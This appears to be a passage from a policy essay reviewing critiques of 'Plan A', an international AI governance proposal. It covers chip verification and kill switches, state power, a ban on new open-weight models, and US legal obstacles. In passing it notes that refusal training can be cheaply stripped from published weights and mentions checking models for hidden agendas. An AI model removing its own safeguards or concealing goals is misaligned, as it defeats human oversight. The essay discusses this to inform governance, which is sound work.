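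Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that built-in checks could increase sales. Washington could allow more exports if it could be sure how the chips would be used, and data centers could prove to their customers that nobody had altered their work. The first benefit is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where BIS now requires licenses because it fears diversion. But a suspicious buyer would dislike the same assurances that satisfy Washington, and would want to know who else could read the chip's reports and whether anyone could switch the chip off. A ping that reveals only a rough location would raise less concern about either.

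### Who would hold the power

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, accuses Plan A's writers of worrying about powerful companies while forgetting what powerful governments have done. In remarks quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he says that the worst horrors of the past mostly involved the state, and that the plan would give governments the tools for "deep repression and control". The plan's inspections would detect a country that broke the deal, but they weren't designed to stop a government from abusing its own access.

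The writers reply that the AI race concentrates power too. The AI Futures Project argues that if one company built superintelligence first and managed to control it, a handful of people or even one person would command the only such systems in the world for some months. Under Plan A, other companies could catch up because everyone would have to publish their research. Alexander reports a forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. The writers also say that the US government already has great power over AI companies. In 2026 it temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because of fears about hacking and terrorism.

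Buterin, in remarks that Zvi quotes, distinguishes a switch that stops everyone's chips from one that lets its owner cut off chosen opponents while keeping its own chips running. Plan A's switch is the first kind, which he thinks is much less dangerous because whoever uses it suffers too. That helps protect governments from each other, but it doesn't protect citizens from their own government. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold over China even if China never led the world in AI.

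Governments might also adopt only the parts of the plan they liked. Alexander, who helped with the scenario, worries that a less idealistic government would keep the restrictions and drop the duty to publish research. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks this is likely, because the governments and companies carrying out the plan would be better off without its safeguards. The AI Futures Project answers that governments could turn authoritarian under any other plan too, which is true, but other plans might not leave them with taps already installed.

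### The ban on new open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run, alter and keep using the model without permission. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. It would not restrict existing ones, and Alexander stresses that nobody would search people's computers for them. He still considers the ban a real loss of freedom.

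*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains why its writers would publish research but not model weights. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with the weights can remove that training using little computing power. Someone with only the research must train a model from scratch, which takes a large cluster that inspectors could find.

For most users, published research is a poor substitute for a model's weights, because a university or a small company can run a finished model on a few chips but can't afford to repeat the training. The plan says the research would be better than the weights for checking whether a model had a hidden agenda. A commenter who preferred the weights pointed out that many existing methods for examining a model need only those. One of the plan's writers then conceded that most of the training data would not be public.

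The ban may do less harm than it seems to if companies stop releasing open-weight models anyway. Alexander puts the cost of training the latest of these models at over $100 million and doubts that anyone would give away one that cost $10 billion. But if he is right, the ban would also achieve little. The AI Futures Project says that Plan A would still work without the ban. A government could also use chip registries and location checks to monitor every AI chip in the country while letting companies publish their models.

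### Obstacles in American law

Bernabei and colleagues, who were students at Harvard Law School, expect privacy to be the main legal difficulty inside the United States. They cite the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute. So it remains unclear whether the government can force a company to open up its own product. This question matters more for taps and built-in monitors than for a registry, which only needs companies to report what they already know.

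One proposal for limiting the intrusion is to have built-in monitors collect very little, such as snapshots of a model's weights or a sign that training had passed a size limit. The weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so snapshots of them would give away much more than the size of a training run.

The Supreme Court has also been more accepting of record-keeping rules than of surprise inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. The hotels hadn't challenged the duty to keep the registers. The court also said it had recognized only four industries with such a long history of close regulation that owners can't expect privacy from inspectors: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Congress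 could therefore probably require a chip registry, but unannounced inspections of data centers might need a warrant or other review unless the courts added AI chips to that list.

Plan A's other rules would face more legal trouble. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so companies forced to publish their research might demand compensation. The ban on open weights might face a free-speech challenge. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights may not qualify, because they are long lists of numbers that no person wrote and few could interpret.

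Monitoring also requires legal authority. BIS's powers cover only exports, and its lawyers may have to defend even the November 2026 remote-access rule. Friedman criticizes Plan A for imagining that an alarmed president could quickly compel the AI companies, reorganize the country's data centers and commit the United States to a decade of foreign inspections. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a later president might still withdraw from it.
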